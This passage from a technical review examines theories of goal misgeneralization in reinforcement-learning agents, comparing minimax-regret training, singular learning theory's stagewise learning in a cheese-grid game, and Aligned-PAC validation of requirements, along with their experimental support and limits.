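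Suppose the coin in the corridor is in cell 1 in 1% of training episodes and 90% of deployment episodes. If we ignore discounting, an agent that always walks to cell 5 averages 0.99 out of a possible 1 in training, but 0.1 in deployment.

Training usually stops a little short of the best possible score. The first theorem therefore allows training to end at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is at most ε, at least one of these policies will, in use, be optimal for the proxy goal but fall short on the intended goal by more than βC. The proof generalizes the corridor example. Pursuing the proxy loses no score in ordinary situations and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so it lowers the average by at most α. Friedl and colleagues' theorem requires two goals to have the same best policies throughout training, whereas this one allows some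 training situations to distinguish the goals.

The proposed remedy changes the training objective to minimax regret. An agent's regret in a situation is the best possible score there minus the agent's score. During training, an adversary chooses situations to make this regret as large as possible, and the agent learns to keep that maximum low. An agent that always walks to cell 5 has a regret of 0 when the coin is in cell 5 and 1 when it is in cell 1. The adversary would therefore put the coin in cell 1 every time, and the agent's average score would drop from 0.99 to 0 until it learned to follow the coin.

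The adversary has to maximize the agent's regret, not minimize its score. An adversary that minimized the score could choose mazes in which the agent cannot reach the reward. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the agent would learn nothing from it. But the agent's regret is then also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing that maze.

The second theorem is that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the policy also scores within ε of the best possible in use, whatever mix of the available situations it meets. The agent can see which situation it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If a policy's maximum regret is at most ε, its regret is at most ε in every situation, so its average regret is at most ε in any mix.

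This guarantee nearly restates its premise, because a policy with a maximum regret near zero already does nearly as well as possible in every available situation. The hard part is finding such a policy. The method also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing situations and a way to generate those situations, but developers do not need to know in advance what the proxy goal is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none of them and with only them. Ordinary training drew mazes from a fixed mix.

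| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

With smaller shares, agents still did well in the ordinary mazes but pursued the proxy in the distinguishing ones.

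The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also made small random changes to the stored mazes. In the first game, all the methods worked when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the mix. The best results came from ACCEL when an algorithm calculated the highest possible score in each maze, a combination that worked in all three games at every positive share tested. With no distinguishing mazes in the mix, ACCEL could still succeed if its random changes could create some.

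Outside such games, there is often no way to calculate the highest possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating it with the best score the agent had ever achieved in each maze. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in mazes where chests are scarce, so the estimated regret was too low in those mazes, which were the ones that mattered.

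This framework passes the first test and extends the identifiability theorems by measuring how much a rare situation counts. Its first theorem fails the second test by design. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they describe the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. The theorem does not explain why, with 1% distinguishing mazes, ordinary training went wrong in the corner game but not in the dish game.

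The predictions do get the direction of change right. Training on a larger share of distinguishing mazes helped. Much longer training, which should bring the policy closer to the optimum, helped slightly in the dish game. In a maze, researchers can easily compute the best score and check which goal a policy serves. For an open-ended task given to a language model, developers would have to estimate regret, and a poor estimate can mislead the adversary, as it did in the keys game.

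### Why an agent might learn the corner first

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with the inductive bias that the previous framework leaves out. It studies an idealized Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the network's parameters and raises the probability of settings that do well on the data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. After n episodes, their learner gives a parameter setting w a probability proportional to

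φ(w) · e^(−n·Gₙ(w))

Here φ(w) is the starting probability and Gₙ(w) is an estimate, from those episodes, of the policy's average regret.

Many nearby settings produce almost the same policy, so the probability of a policy depends on the volume of its region of parameter space as well as on its regret. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so a low free energy means a high probability. Around a setting w₀ where regret is at a local minimum,

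Fₙ ≈ n·Gₙ(w₀) + λ·ln n

The local learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good settings shrinks as we tolerate less extra regret. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by roughly 2^λ.

Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and its extra regret is a². A tolerance of t then allows any value of b and values of a from −√t to √t, so the volume is proportional to t^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the extra regret is a² + b², the allowed settings form a disc of area πt, so λ is 1. λ is lower in the first case because b doesn't affect performance. In a large network, a low λ means that the policy needs precise values for few of the parameters, so it can occupy a large region, much as a small network can inside a bigger one.

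The formula implies a trade-off between regret and complexity. Suppose a simple policy has a regret that is higher by δG, and a better policy has a coefficient that is higher by δλ. Their free energies are equal at the number of episodes n* for which

n* / ln n* = δλ / δG

The learner favours the simple policy before this point and the better one afterwards. If δλ is 200 and δG is 0.1, the right-hand side is 2,000 and n* is about 20,000 episodes. If δG is only 0.01, n* is about 250,000.

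This connects the theory to the share α in the previous framework. A policy that heads for the corner loses reward only when the cheese is somewhere else. If such episodes are rare, δG is small and the learner favours the corner for a long time. If there are none, δG is zero and the learner favours the simpler policy no matter how long it trains.

Elliott and colleagues looked for such stages in a simplified version of the corner game, an open grid of 11 by 11 cells. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The game has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly. They estimated λ by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones and averaged the results over 25 networks.

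| Stage | Behaviour | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The agents stayed in each stage for a long time and moved to the next one quickly. At each change, regret fell and λ rose sharply. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, stopping after about 2,000 updates would have produced an agent that heads for the corner, even though the reward was correct and many episodes distinguished the two goals. They suggest that goal misgeneralization in general may arise this way, when the amount of training available favours a simpler policy over a better one.

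They chose the settings that most often produced all three stages. When the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents skipped the second stage.

The timing of the changes supports the theory only in part. Elliott and colleagues note that more random placements give an agent a stronger incentive to leave the first stage, so by the formula it should leave earlier. In their runs, it left later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the equation they fitted to the runs puts the change from stage 1 to stage 2 at about 850 updates when 40% of placements are random, and at about 990 when 60% are. Gradient descent need not follow the Bayesian schedule, so this result does not contradict the theorem, but it limits what the formula can predict about real training.

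### How far can we trust the free energy formula?

Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relation between their Bayesian learner and gradient descent as an open problem. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a 2023 essay, argues that this does not count against the theory, since gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. That may be too generous, because in Peleg and Hein's experiments with small datasets, gradient descent generalized clearly better than random draws from the networks that fit the data.

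The essay's main objection is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. Its example is a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more parameters. The essay says this model favours complicated polynomials over simple ones, because more of their parameters can vary without changing the function. Daniel Murfet, who later co-wrote the paper on the grid game, was unsure about this example but agreed that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to represent something with a particular model's parameters, and was never meant to measure the length of the shortest program.

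Both sides can be right. According to the theory, learning favours policies that are simple for the network, but the theory doesn't specify which policies those are. Before the experiment, nobody could have used the formula to predict that "go to the corner" would have a lower λ than "go to the cheese". The essay also argues that in ordinary networks, functions with a low λ probably are simple. That would make the theory's predictions more useful, but the evidence for it would have to come from outside the theory.

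*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different problem. The formula describes what happens when the number of parameters stays fixed and the amount of data grows to infinity. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, they might need an exponentially large amount of data to approach that limit. The essay gives the example of networks that learn modular addition. Another theory correctly predicts the quantities measured in these networks, and the best single region of parameter space does not determine their free energy. The essay concludes that estimates of λ can be informative even where the formula does not explain them. So the rise of λ in the grid game could be a real regularity without being evidence for the theorem.

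Even with these reservations, singular learning theory does better on the second test than the other theories of goals considered so far. It weights the policies instead of only listing them, although the weights belong to an idealized learner. It also depends on the data, through the regret. More training should lead to better and more complex policies, and it did in the grid game, but the paper does not test larger networks. Regret and λ can both be measured in principle, but the estimates of λ are noisy, with a standard deviation of 85 around an average of 329 in the third stage. The researchers tested the order of the stages but not the predicted value of n*.

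### Treating requirements as data

Developers rarely have one reward function that captures everything they want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A model's average score can improve because it predicts routine driving better, even if it gets worse at handling rare hazards.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose using many separate requirements instead. Each requirement consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and the highest acceptable average loss. One might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another its collision rate in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the first requirement, imitating people even more closely cannot make up for failing the second. They call these requirements "proxies", but the word has a different meaning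 in "proxy goal".

Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, builds on Valiant's probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner receives examples drawn from a distribution. Here the learner receives requirements drawn from a distribution, and then examples for each. The question is whether a learner that does well on the training requirements also does well on new ones. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and a violation is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold. The misalignment gap, the counterpart of the generalization gap, is the average violation over the population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements.

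Their first theorem says how much testing it takes to estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The tester needs N new requirements and k new examples of each, where

N = 8·ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is ln 80, or 4.382. N is therefore 8 × 4.382 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. The tester also draws at random from the training requirements 3,506 times, with ten new examples each time, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10, or 70,120 examples.

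Two sources of error determine these numbers. With 3,506 requirements, chance variation has the required probability of contributing at most √(4.382 / 7,012), or 0.025. Having only ten examples of each requirement adds at most 1/(4 × 10), or 0.025, because chance can make a system appear to exceed a threshold that it actually meets. The total error is at most 0.05 for each of the two averages and 0.1 for the difference between them.

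An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse, because a system that failed one requirement in ten completely, with a loss of 1 where the threshold was 0, would have an average violation of 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more complicated estimator for which the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

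A pass-or-fail check requires much less testing. If a system passes tests on 60 new requirements, with 35 examples of each, the tester can accept that its true loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements. A system worse than this would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests. But a good system may fail the check by chance, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

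These results hold for any system that was fixed before the test, no matter how many parameters it has or how it was trained. Kawaguchi and colleagues' held-out bound is independent of capacity for the same reason. If developers use the results to improve the system, they need new requirements for the next test.

The old theory's problem recurs when we ask how many training requirements a system needs before it will do well on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave this question open. They mention that uniform convergence would answer it for a finite hypothesis class, but acknowledge that existing complexity measures often give bounds too loose to explain modern networks. A theory of alignment that answered the question with a capacity bound would repeat the classical mistake almost exactly.

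They do propose a way to satisfy the training requirements, which is to train a model on a weighted average of the losses, give more weight to the requirements it violates, train another model, and repeat. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The guarantee assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training comes close enough to the lowest possible weighted average loss. With 1,000 requirements, a net margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires training about 32,000 models. Fewer may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

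All the validation results assume that the requirements are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose each requirement in the corridor specifies a different starting cell or time limit, but the coin is always in cell 5. An agent that walks to cell 5 could pass all 3,506 tests, and the theorem would correctly give a small gap for that population of requirements, but it would not cover a coin in cell 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, and warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. If the AI writing the requirements looked for weaknesses by adapting to the system under test, the requirements would no longer come from a fixed distribution and the theorems would not apply.

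The validation theorem does well on the four tests because it relies on direct evaluation. Its result depends on the data, it concerns the system that training produced, its error shrinks as the number of requirements grows, and anyone can repeat the measurement. But it predicts nothing before the system exists. The learning side of the framework does not yet make a prediction to test.

### Where the comparison breaks

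Classical theory was too pessimistic about new data of the same kind as the training data. An agent with the wrong goal can do well on such data. The CoinRun agents would collect the coin in new levels where it was at the right-hand end, so their generalization gap could be close to zero. The long record of networks doing better than their bounds is therefore weak evidence about goals, which matter most after a distribution shift.

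The bias towards simple functions that explains that record may even work against the intended goal. It helps a network predict new photographs if the true pattern is simple. In the grid game, however, the simpler policy was to head for the corner, and the agents learned it before they learned to find the cheese. The same bias can thus make a network generalize well within its training distribution and misgeneralize its goal outside it. Worst-case theorems about goals may be too pessimistic, as the classical bounds were, but we cannot infer that from the classical case.

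The other difference is that researchers have no way to measure a goal comparable to the way they measure test error. Developers can estimate test error by setting aside some of their data, and theorists learned from such estimates that their bounds were far too high. To study goals, researchers can only observe behaviour in the situations they choose, and several goals may fit whatever they observe.

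Even the definition of a failure is partly a choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues, in their test for goal misgeneralization, formally define goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward, so two researchers could agree on every action an agent takes and still disagree about whether it misgeneralized.

One way around this problem is to predict behaviour in new situations instead of goals. Brown and Young did this for agents that search mazes for coloured shapes, and could count how often their predictions were right. Their full dataset has 298 agents, each with about 4.8 million parameters. A model with 57 fitted numbers, the same for all agents, predicted which of two objects each agent would choose. When they fitted it only to agents that had trained with a single object in the maze, it also predicted the choices of agents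 that had trained with a second, worthless object. At this small scale, researchers can run the same kind of check on a theory of what agents pursue as on a theory of test error.

But Brown and Young fitted their model to choices between pairs of objects, the same situations they wanted to predict. They tested it on agents they had held back, but the data used for fitting already included the new kind of maze. A developer who is worried about a future shift may have no agents that have already been through it. The three frameworks have a similar limit. Minimax-regret training needs a simulator that can produce the distinguishing situations, the free energy formula needs the regret in those situations, and Aligned-PAC needs a distribution of requirements that includes them.
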